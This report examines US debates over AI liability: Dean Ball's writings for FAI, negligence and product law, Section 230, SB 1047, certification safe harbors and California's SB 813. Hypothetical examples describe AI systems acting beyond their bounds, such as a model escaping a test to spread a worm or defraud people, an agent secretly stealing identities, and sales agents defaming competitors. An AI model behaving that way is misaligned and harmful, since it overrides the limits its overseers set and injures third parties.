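# The Foundation for American Innovation on AI Liability, Tort Law and Section 230

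## Who is speaking for the Foundation for American Innovation, and what does US law already say about AI harms?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology policy from the political right. One of its fellows, Dean W. Ball, has written at length about AI liability, or who must pay when an AI system causes harm. In the United States, this is mostly a matter of tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. A separate dispute concerns Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post.

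### FAI and Dean Ball

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *About* page, and later became the Lincoln Network. Graves and Johnson (2023), in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, recall that the founders originally wanted to host events for Washington policymakers and Silicon Valley technologists, who often misunderstood each other. By April 2023, when it changed its name to FAI, the organization also had a policy research team and a team that built software.

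FAI's staff and donors place it on the right, though not exclusively. Zach Graves, now its president, came from the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, and InfluenceWatch lists a colleague who had worked at the Goldwater Institute and the Heritage Foundation. FAI's major supporters include the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, which have long funded conservative causes, but also the Hewlett and Knight foundations and two cryptocurrency foundations. FAI names no AI developer among them, but says it has many other supporters.

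Under FAI's Open Voice Policy, staff may disagree with one another in public, and the organization "generally does not take positions as an institution." Ball's papers on liability therefore express Ball's views and can't be attributed to FAI, to Graves, or to Samuel Hammond, the economist whom *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (2024) credits with strengthening its policy team. FAI has helped circulate the papers, which under the policy does not amount to endorsement. In February 2025, it posted the opening paragraphs of *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) on its site, with a link to the rest in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

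Ball has changed jobs several times while writing about liability, so it matters when each text was written. In early 2025, when his two-part essay on liability came out, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, and a nonresident fellow at FAI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball* page. He then joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as senior policy adviser for AI and was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan that President Trump announced in July 2025. On August 11, FAI announced his return in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025).

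Ball has also been a policy fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI developers. It is unclear whether that fellowship has ended. Ball's online *Biography*, written before the OpenAI job, lists it alongside the FAI post. FAI's *Dean Ball* profile listed it as a previous position in June 2026, but that same month Ball wrote, in the present tense, of having "an affiliation" with Fathom.

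On June 18, 2026, Ball announced in the Hyperdimensional essay *That Untravell'd World* that he was joining OpenAI. He would start on July 6 as Head of Strategic Futures, leading a new team on policy for the most advanced AI systems, and would stay at FAI as a nonresident senior fellow. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, confirmed the continuing FAI post the same day. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that tracks corporate influence on government, still listed both positions in August. Ball told readers that, with some exceptions, nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit the newsletter in advance. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), published on OpenAI's own site in November, carries a note that the views are the author's own.

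Ball published *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional in June 2026, after he had accepted the OpenAI position but before he started. In it he suggests, among other options, that AI companies certified by independent auditors could receive protection from some lawsuits. OpenAI would stand to gain from that, so Ball had a real conflict of interest. He disclosed the coming job and said he was not speaking for OpenAI. The conflict does not explain where the proposal came from, since by his own account he had been writing about the underlying idea for 18 months, starting well before the company approached him.

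### Contract, tort and the making of law

Two people who do business can agree in a contract who will pay if something goes wrong, and courts will enforce it. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone whose computer is ruined by malicious software that a stranger wrote with an AI model usually has no contract with the model's developer.

Tort law covers that person. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not that person is a customer. The duty exists without a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it.

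Most of this law is common law, which judges have made and still make by deciding individual cases. Each of the 50 states has its own version, so the same accident can lead to different results in Ohio and California. Legislatures can override or add to the judges' rules by statute. California did so in 2025 with Assembly Bill 316, under which a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI system acted autonomously. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, one of the three authors above, gives that example in a 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

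### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and it focuses on people's conduct. Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act and similar efforts, which focus on the technology more than on the workers who design, test and maintain it.

A plaintiff has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate these elements with an example. Researchers testing a new model at an AI company prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm gets out of the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and causes serious property damage. The owner of one of those machines sues.

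Duty is easy to establish here because the owner's property was damaged. It would be much harder if the owner had lost only money or suffered only distress, because negligence law recognizes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer would have no negligence claim against the developer or anyone else. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem" and wants courts to solve it by widening the duty.

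Breach means that the company did not take reasonable care, the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. To decide this, courts look at earlier cases, expert opinion and what the rest of the industry does. Ignoring common safety practices counts heavily against a defendant, and breaking a safety statute can be enough to establish breach. But a company that has followed every applicable regulation may still lose, because courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient.

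The plaintiff must then show causation, a sufficiently direct link between the carelessness and the injury. In the worm case, the link is direct. The law is less settled on user misuse, harm that a customer does with an AI system, as when a company releases a model to the public and a criminal uses it to write the worm. Judges today tend to excuse the defendant if the criminal's act was unforeseeable. AI companies would have some difficulty arguing that, since many publicly acknowledge that their models could be misused. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even where the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think states could divide over AI much as they have over guns.

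Last comes damage, an actual injury or loss. A reckless release that happens to hurt nobody gives nobody a negligence claim.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, the defendant pays damages no matter how careful it was. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball gives the example of a neighbor whose dog slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbor is liable however good the fence was. Courts also apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They could conceivably add the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), but judges are generally reluctant to lengthen the list.

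Product liability, the body of law for defective products, is strict for only some kinds of defect. If one kettle in ten thousand leaves the factory with a loose handle, it has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what its maker intended. If every kettle of that model has a handle that burns the user's hand, the fault is a design defect. Ball's essay at first described strict liability as applying to both, but he added a correction a few days later. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law carry great weight with judges, recommended a "risk-utility" test for design defects. The test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, which is much closer to negligence.

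The correction matters for AI because every customer of a chatbot normally gets the same underlying model, so a complaint about its behavior will nearly always be about its design. In states that use the risk-utility test, a product liability suit against an AI developer might then depend on much the same evidence as a negligence suit. Other states give more weight to whether the product was as safe as consumers legitimately expect, which could favor plaintiffs.

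All this assumes that an AI model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product, except when it came inside a physical object. Two years later Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved the question, although the first court to rule on an AI model had been, in his view, too willing to apply product liability.

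### What statutes can change

Legislatures can change this in several ways. One is ex ante regulation, which sets requirements that a company must meet before any harm occurs, such as licenses, tests or disclosures. California and New York passed laws in 2025, and Illinois in 2026, that require the leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage severe risks.

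A safe harbor, by contrast, protects those who meet stated conditions from certain lawsuits. Without one, a developer that has met a safety standard can use that as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still disagree. A safe harbor defeats the claims it covers even if a jury would have found the developer careless. Its effect therefore depends heavily on the details, especially who sets the conditions and which claims are covered.

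Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. Since tort law is mostly state law, Congress could use preemption to narrow it for AI nationwide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* describes a White House framework that calls for a single national standard in place of differing state AI laws. The framework also recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully.

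Section 230 already limits some state tort claims. It provides that an online service shall not be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" party (quoted in Reason, 2023). A person defamed in a social media post can therefore usually sue whoever wrote it, but not the site. Generative AI complicates this because, as Cistulli (2026) observes in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, it creates its own content.

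### SB 1047 and the law that applied anyway

A California bill, SB 1047, made liability a prominent AI policy question in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harms and to write and follow safety plans, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

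Many people on both sides argued as though the bill would introduce liability to an industry that had none. Ball later wrote that he had shared in a great deal of confusion on the subject, and that working through it led to the 2025 essays. He concluded that AI is not free from liability until a legislator decides otherwise.

Legal scholars with quite different policy views agree. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who favor regulation over tort law if forced to choose, made the same point in May 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature. Ramakrishnan wrote more precisely in a 2026 article that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The veto did not change that duty of care. California mainly lost the part of the bill that would have operated before anyone was hurt, along with a statutory statement of what developers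 of very large models owed the public.

Plaintiffs are already suing AI developers under existing law. In California, they filed seven suits against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her son had formed a harmful dependency on a roleplaying chatbot that led to his suicide. Fathom reports that the court let a negligence claim proceed based on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks when they released the product. That ruling did not find the developers negligent, and Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. Most viable tort claims end in settlement, which gives judges few chances to say what reasonable care requires of an AI developer.

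## Can court-made tort law take the place of AI rules written in advance?

Ball became more relaxed about leaving AI to judges during 2025. In February he described the growth of American tort liability as a policy failure. That autumn he drafted a federal bill in which he preferred tort law to fixed rules for AI. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because he was comparing tort law with different alternatives.

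### The case against strict liability

In 2014 a hose broke and covered Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California, in the weedkiller Roundup. Doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin lymphoma a few months later. He sued the manufacturer, Monsanto, and a San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, later reduced to $21 million on appeal. Some 154,000 similar suits have cost Monsanto and its parent company more than $10 billion. The Environmental Protection Agency had rated the chemical an unlikely carcinogen, and Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he finds it absurd that a jury can overrule the specialists. The science was less one-sided than he implies. He lists the World Health Organization among the bodies that agree with the EPA, but its cancer research agency classified the chemical in 2015 as probably carcinogenic to humans.

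Ball traces such verdicts to the middle of the 20th century. Until then, contracts settled most questions of who paid for an injury, and a buyer who had been even slightly careless could lose a negligence case outright. Mass production made these rules harsh, since customers could not bargain with large manufacturers. Judges and scholars, among them Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, William Prosser and Guido Calabresi, wanted manufacturers to pay for injuries to give them a reason to make safer products. Insurance would spread the cost. Courts began applying strict liability to products, and in a 1964 case against Ford, Traynor wrote that it applied even where a contract limited liability.

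Insurance became more expensive and harder to get. Medical malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Day-care centers and city governments struggled to afford coverage, and some cities could not buy it at all, so they cancelled recreation programs and removed diving boards from swimming pools. Ball repeats the tort critic Peter Huber's comparison of the system to a casino, in which a few plaintiffs win large sums and most get nothing.

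Ball calls the whole episode a failure, but his evidence doesn't fully support that, because he also writes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved. The insurance crisis shows that the reform was expensive, but without that number he can't show whether it was worth the expense. He also mainly criticizes strict liability rather than tort law as a whole. He suggests negligence as a more lenient alternative, though he distrusts promises that liability will start a "race to the top" in AI safety, since the mid-century reformers promised much the same. His correction on design defects narrows his criticism further, because it means the system had already become more lenient well before anyone sued a chatbot company.

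In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball explains that software companies have mostly escaped tort suits because tort law deals mainly with physical harm, lawyers have struggled to define what a careful programmer does, and customers accept license terms that disclaim responsibility. Ball thinks this protection is weakening. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars over alleged problems with its iPhone battery software, and a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a feature of Snap's app. No statute shields software in general, so judges could end the protection without new legislation. Ball therefore considers doing nothing the riskiest course for AI companies. Two cases against very large firms are weak evidence of a trend, but the later suits against AI developers add to it.

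Ball was inclined to let AI companies and their customers divide the risk by contract. A reader commented on the essay that this overlooks people who never signed anything. When a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented it. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the bystander would have no say in the terms.

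### Using AI and developing it

Two months later, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), Ball distinguished between the use of AI and the development of frontier models, which the February essays had mostly not done. He thinks tort law works reasonably well when a person or business harms someone by using AI, because judges can respond to real injuries while legislators would have to guess at future ones. He thinks it is much less suitable for governing how companies develop frontier models.

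Ball accepts that developers should answer for their own conduct, but he objects to holding them liable for users' misuse. If an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, he writes, the company could and likely should face liability. Misuse is different because negligence depends on what a defendant could reasonably foresee, and with a technology as general as intelligence, it is hard to name a misuse that nobody could have foreseen. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would fare worst. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can always take more precautions, so a plaintiff could always point to something the open-weight developer failed to do. Ball thinks this would amount to strict liability in practice.

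Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its role.

Tort litigation is also expensive. By Ball's account, victims receive roughly 50% of the money awarded, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Under the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people without a lawsuit against the manufacturer, victims receive about 85%. The comparison somewhat overstates the program's advantage, since a fund for one class of product doesn't have to work out who was at fault. Nobody has yet proposed a list of standard AI injuries that such a fund could cover.

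Ball also objects that very few tort cases reach trial, so courts produce little precedent, and that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real standards for frontier AI. Fathom, citing Ball, adds that jurors might have to decide whether a company's choice of safety tests was reasonable ten years earlier, in a field that had since changed. Ball's two objections are in some tension, because juries will seldom set standards if nearly every case settles. Ball would presumably answer that rare rulings matter more, and he does warn that one bad decision could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

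### A bill that relies on the courts

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a model federal statute that Ball drafted after leaving the White House. In its opening section, he writes that tort law is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a fast-changing technology.

Under the bill, a court hearing a claim of harm from AI should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control" over it. Ball defines material control as having both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the situation that caused the harm. A company running a chatbot on its own servers would probably have it, but a company that published an open-weight model two years ago would probably not have it over a stranger's copy. This eases the worry about open-weight developers only slightly,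 because the bill creates no presumption for either side, adds no new defense and doesn't change who has to prove what. A judge could consider both factors and still let the case go to a jury.

The bill also contains rules written in advance. Developers that make language models mainly for children would have to publish a document describing how they intend their models to behave. So would developers that have at least 25 million monthly US users and offer products minors might foreseeably use. Any developer that had spent $1 billion or more on AI research and development in the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both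 duties.

For three years, states would not be able to place new obligations on how developers train, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. General law, including the common law, would still apply, so parents could sue over a chatbot's role in a child's suicide. But their state could not pass a new law on how developers must train chatbots to prevent such suicides.

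### Railroads and reasonable care

In an essay for Big Think, Ball makes the historical case for trusting courts. The common law that the United States inherited from Britain favored landowners who wanted nothing around them to change. When trains began hitting livestock, most precedent would have required the railroads to fence their tracks. Courts in the Northern states, with little involvement from legislatures, decided that the country needed railroads quickly and made the neighboring landowners build the fences. They also made passengers responsible for protecting their cargo from jolts, although carriers had traditionally been strictly liable for goods.

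The history shows that judges can adapt old law to a new technology, but they may not adapt it fairly. Farmers had to pay for fences that railroads would otherwise have built. Ball himself says the judges followed the attitudes of their time, and the law arguably turned against new development again in the 20th century.

In February, he was alarmed that judges had built strict liability without a single vote. He now considers it an advantage that the common law can adapt without waiting for a legislature. He also cites the softening of the 1990s, which he had at first overlooked, as evidence that the common law can correct itself, whereas he thinks regulation too often only gets stricter.

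Ball's modern example is the suit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The chatbot reportedly discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and offered him information about suicide methods. His parents filed suit in California on August 26, 2025, according to Ramakrishnan. No legislature had specifically prohibited what they allege, but Ball argues that they could still sue because OpenAI already owed a duty of reasonable care. His example relies only on the filing, though, and the suit could still fail.

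Ball also thinks tort law could speed up the adoption of AI. If a diagnostic tool proves more accurate than doctors, a doctor who won't use it may no longer be taking reasonable care, and a patient whose illness the doctor missed could sue. But courts judge care partly by what others in the field do, so the doctor might face little risk until many colleagues had adopted the tool.

Most of these positions reflect one view applied to different questions. Ball is wary of strict liability throughout, and even in April he thought tort law suitable for most uses of AI. In April he was also comparing lawsuits with his own plan for private certification, while the bill compares them with static rules and licensing, which he likes less. His view did change on frontier developers. He had called it an "exceptionally high level of risk" to let courts set the first standards for them, but his bill would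 let courts do so and offers developers no safe harbor. The bill may have been a fallback, since by June 2026 he was again suggesting that certified companies could receive some protection from lawsuits.

### Harm too large to pay for

Tort law encourages care by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm. Even if the victims win every case, they can recover at most 5% of their losses.

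The incentive to prevent the disaster shrinks in the same proportion. Suppose a $1 billion safety program would have made the disaster one percentage point less likely. That reduction is worth $10 billion to society (1% of $1 trillion) but at most $500 million to the owners (1% of the $50 billion they could lose), so they come out ahead by skipping the program. Insurance would help only up to the policy limit.

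In Big Think, Ball concedes that tort law may appeal less to people whose main worry is catastrophe. He had written in February 2025 that managers tend to put such risks aside. Cases also take years, and doctrine can differ from state to state. Ball recommends tort law as a "near-to-medium-term solution" but is far from certain that it can work as a complete system in the long run.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for tort liability in AI, but he thinks the prospect of bankruptcy does more than weaken a company's incentive to be careful. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so until the case ends it may rationally take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He calls this a "gamble for resurrection." The developer in the invented case might rush out its next model with less testing. Liability also gives companies a reason not to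 investigate or disclose the harm they may be causing. This is especially damaging in AI because most of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

Legislatures could counter some of this. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate, and personal liability for directors who cause a catastrophe without having hired independent evaluators. He doubts these measures would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to look for and reduce risks, and to give outsiders the power to check. Ball's bill goes part of the way. It would require the largest developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and explain when and how they use outside evaluators, but it would not require them to use any.

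Ramakrishnan's own view has shifted. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI," he argued that stricter regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. His 2026 article cites an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Ball's case for relying on courts has a similar premise, that nobody yet knows the nature or size of the risks, so it weakens as people learn more about them.

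### Too little liability, or too much

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) thinks negligence law is too lenient on AI developers. He compares them to the driver of an SUV who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but generally not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to check whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the harm whether or not it had been careful, so it would have to weigh the whole risk itself.

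Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would apply this idea to AI agents. If a user told an agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent secretly stole people's identities, the victims would currently have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Under the bill, they could recover from the developer by showing that the conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

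One reply, drawn from Ball's history, is that insurers may refuse to cover such open-ended liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that higher insurance costs could make strict liability harm the people it exists to protect. Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, so judges may hear more of this argument. Ramakrishnan objects that much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Weil thinks the rewards of AI are large enough that companies will invest anyway. He may be right, but the 5% ceiling still applies to strict liability.

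R Street, a free-market think tank, thinks tort law already does too much damage. Its paper *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* draws on Huber and the Yale scholar George Priest, two critics of tort law whom Ball had also cited in 2025. R Street argues that an AI product may pass from a research lab to a specialist firm to an app, and that no company along the way can predict how much of the blame a court will give it. It also argues that developers settle weak claims to avoid years of litigation, and that small developers may not survive. R Street would rely more on industry standards and on disclosure that increases with risk, though it accepts liability when a defective system causes a tangible injury.

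R Street also says that lawyers and overhead absorb 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of tort costs, well above the half that Ball reported, which would leave injured people only 20 to 30 cents. It argues that arbitration clauses and procedural rules increasingly keep injured people out of court, but also that lawsuits threaten to overwhelm AI developers. These positions are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if weak claims settle while strong ones never get a hearing, but R Street gives no figures on AI cases that would show this.

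### Liability instead of regulation

In September 2026 several people on the right made a simpler argument than Ball's, that liability could replace regulation. *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (City Journal, 2026), published on September 4 by the Manhattan Institute, another free-market think tank, presents the traditional tort system as well equipped for the task. A week later, *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (Bolt, 2026) reported the views of the institute's research director, Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), who would rely on existing tort law and may see no need for a new regulator. Glock also discussed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and acknowledged that there is no tort case without actual damages.

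The investor David Sacks then promoted an interview in which another investor, Joe Lonsdale, called for holding AI companies liable and attacked regulation. On September 17 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026). He agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but sees no reason to give up regulation in return, since aviation has both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added cars, drugs and financial services as examples. Liability and regulation can clearly coexist, since they do in those industries, but we can't infer from this how much regulation AI needs.

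At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. Marcus writes that by 2026 Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

*The Real AI Fear* (Kessler, 2026), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, argued that liability pushes companies toward safety much more effectively than regulation. Kessler's evidence is that in 2026 BMW and Mercedes paused the rollout of systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, in favor of systems that require the driver to keep watching. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, because courts would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in the more automated car. Even if he is right, the carmakers were subject to regulation as well as liability, since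 German regulators had approved both companies' systems in 2024.

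## Should developers who meet safety standards be protected from lawsuits over misuse?

Since early 2025, Ball has suggested versions of a trade in which AI developers accept outside oversight of their safety work in return for legal protection from some lawsuits. Legislators have shown much more interest in the oversight than in the protection.

### Regulators, best practices and contracts

In the February 2025 essay that the Foundation for American Innovation excerpted on its site, Ball sketched two compromises. Under the first, developers overseen by a central regulator would get complete immunity or a firm cap on their liability. The regulator could be a government agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like FINRA, which oversees securities brokers. Under the second, the companies or a standards body would write best practices, and developers that followed them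 would have an effective safe harbor. A startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. Ball worried about the politics of central regulators, and he expected any limit on liability to erode over time, as earlier limits had.

Ball found contracts negotiated by AI systems more appealing. Suppose a florist and a hospital both want to use the same AI agent. The developer's AI would estimate the risk of each use and propose terms, and each customer's AI would bargain over them. The florist might get a generous promise to cover its losses, and the hospital a much smaller one. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and developers would have to publish basic facts about their models so that customers could judge the risk. In exchange, developers would get protection from tort claims. Ball did not think contracts alone could deal with catastrophes,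 such as a pandemic that a drug company accidentally starts while doing research with an AI scientist. He suggested collective insurance for those, like the nuclear industry's.

The obvious difficulty is bystanders, who have signed nothing. A reader whom another commenter called "Cullen" raised this in the comments on Hyperdimensional. Ball replied that safety advocates "myopically obsess" over harm to third parties, that contracts can provide for some of it, and that he suspected the remaining cases were fairly rare. He gave no evidence for this, and fraud and hacking mostly injure people who have no contract with the developer. A contract between the developer and a criminal who uses its model to hurt someone does not help the victim, and another commenter asked who should pay if the criminal has no money.

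Cullen also objected to the best-practices safe harbor because it would stop juries from questioning standards that companies with money at stake might have written themselves. Cullen thought the idea would look much better with public oversight, which Ball's next proposal included.

### The certification plan

Ball's April 2025 paper drew on "regulatory markets," an idea from the scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A legislature, ideally Congress, would create a commission of government officials and outside experts. The commission would license several private governance bodies, which would set safety standards and certify developers. It would check that each body was competent and independent of the industry, and it could later investigate the body and revoke its license. It would not have broad power to write its own rules.

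Developers would decide whether to join and which private body would audit them each year. A certified developer would be immune from all tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, but it would still have to obey statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights law. It would also remain liable for its own conduct, including an internal test from which a model escapes. The immunity would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior (a much more serious lapse than ordinary carelessness), and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. Developers that did not join would face the same liability as they do now.

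Ball also offers weaker versions. The immunity could end above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Or certification could create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the court assumes the developer was careful unless the plaintiff produces evidence that it wasn't. Ball thinks some companies might not join in exchange for weaker protection.

Competition between the bodies is supposed to keep costs down and encourage new methods, but it also lets developers pick the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is to tie developers' immunity to the license of the body that certifies them. If a lenient body certifies Companies A and B, and B's model causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the body's license, and both companies then lose their immunity. A therefore has a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency.

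This would work better in an industry with hundreds of companies. Only a handful develop frontier models, and if most of them used the same body, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. A commission might well hesitate to do that. A developer could then be safer with a lax body that everyone uses than with a strict one that few use. And if revocation doesn't apply to harm that has already happened, B's victims gain nothing, and A can get its protection back by moving to another body. The threat would probably stop any one body from becoming notoriously lax, but it would do less to stop all of them from slowly lowering their standards.

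### Is AI like electricity?

Ball wants to exempt misuse in particular because he expects AI to become a platform on which most other activity depends, like railroads, telephones, electricity and the internet. Someone who loses money to a telephone scam can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if it neglects its lines and they start a fire, but not if a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. He argues that if the owner were liable for everything people did with that intelligence, the "cognition industry" would not last long.

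Ball also gives a more ordinary example. A struggling company tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and a few of them defame competitors. The competitors could sue the company, the startup that built the agents or the developer of the underlying model. Ball expects them to sue the developer because it has the most money. Their lawyer could use the developer's published safety framework to show that it knew about the risks. Several states now require such frameworks, so developers would have to write documents that could be used against them in court.

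Ball acknowledges that the platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and that legislators chose to control their dangers through statutes. The comparison therefore supports limits on liability only alongside serious regulation. His plan includes some regulation, but private bodies write the standards, and developers can choose not to join, while a power company can't opt out of its regulator.

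AI developers also have more control over misuse than a power company does. Electricity works equally well for a refrigerator and a scam, but developers can train a model to refuse to help with a scam. If they run the model on their own servers, they can watch for customers who try. Ball's own paper lists monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. The electricity comparison fits open-weight models better, since their developers cannot monitor how people use them.

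### A $10 million fraud

A hypothetical case shows how much the safe harbor would affect what a developer owes. A customer uses a developer's model to send convincing fake invoices and cheats small businesses out of $10 million. The customer is liable for all of it but has only $200,000 left. The example assumes that the court allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss, which many courts would not, and that a liable developer must cover the entire shortfall. The developer would then pay the following amounts.

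| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless | Developer was grossly negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | $9.8 million | $9.8 million |
| Strict liability that covers misuse | $9.8 million | $9.8 million | $9.8 million |
| Negligence with Ball's safe harbor | $0 | $0 | $9.8 million |

Compared with ordinary negligence, the safe harbor changes the result only when a certified developer was careless but not grossly negligent. For example, if its engineers noticed that the model was helping with invoice fraud and took a month to fix it, the victims would recover 2 cents on the dollar. Careful developers would also benefit, because they would face fewer trials and less risk that a jury wrongly finds them careless. They would still face some litigation, since plaintiffs would allege gross negligence and a court would have to look into it.

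Strict liability gives the victims the most, but the version in the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would not cover this case, because the customer intended the fraud.

Ball could reply that yearly audits would prevent more frauds than the threat of lawsuits does. If so, the public would be better off overall, but the remaining victims of careless developers would still bear their own losses. The federal vaccine program that Ball cites compensates injured people, but his safe harbor includes no compensation fund.

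### SB 813 loses its shield

California was already considering a much broader version. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. Under the bill, the attorney general would designate private certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, notes that Fathom hoped to become one of them.

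As first drafted, the bill made certification a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. It protected businesses that used a certified model as well as the developer, and it wasn't limited to misuse. The committee's analysis describes a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Ball's plan does not go that far, because it excludes recklessness and self-driving cars.

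The analysis also warned that certifiers would lower their standards to win customers, and that businesses would avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could accuse them of intentional harm. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the bill. So did the state Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet, even though companies like their members stood to gain the immunity. The two business groups objected that the criteria were vague and that the certifying bodies excluded industry.

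McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that would protect only developers, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. By January 2026 the protection was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives." In August, legislators also removed a planned state commission and state-written safety standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed those changes but still objected to the rest of the bill.

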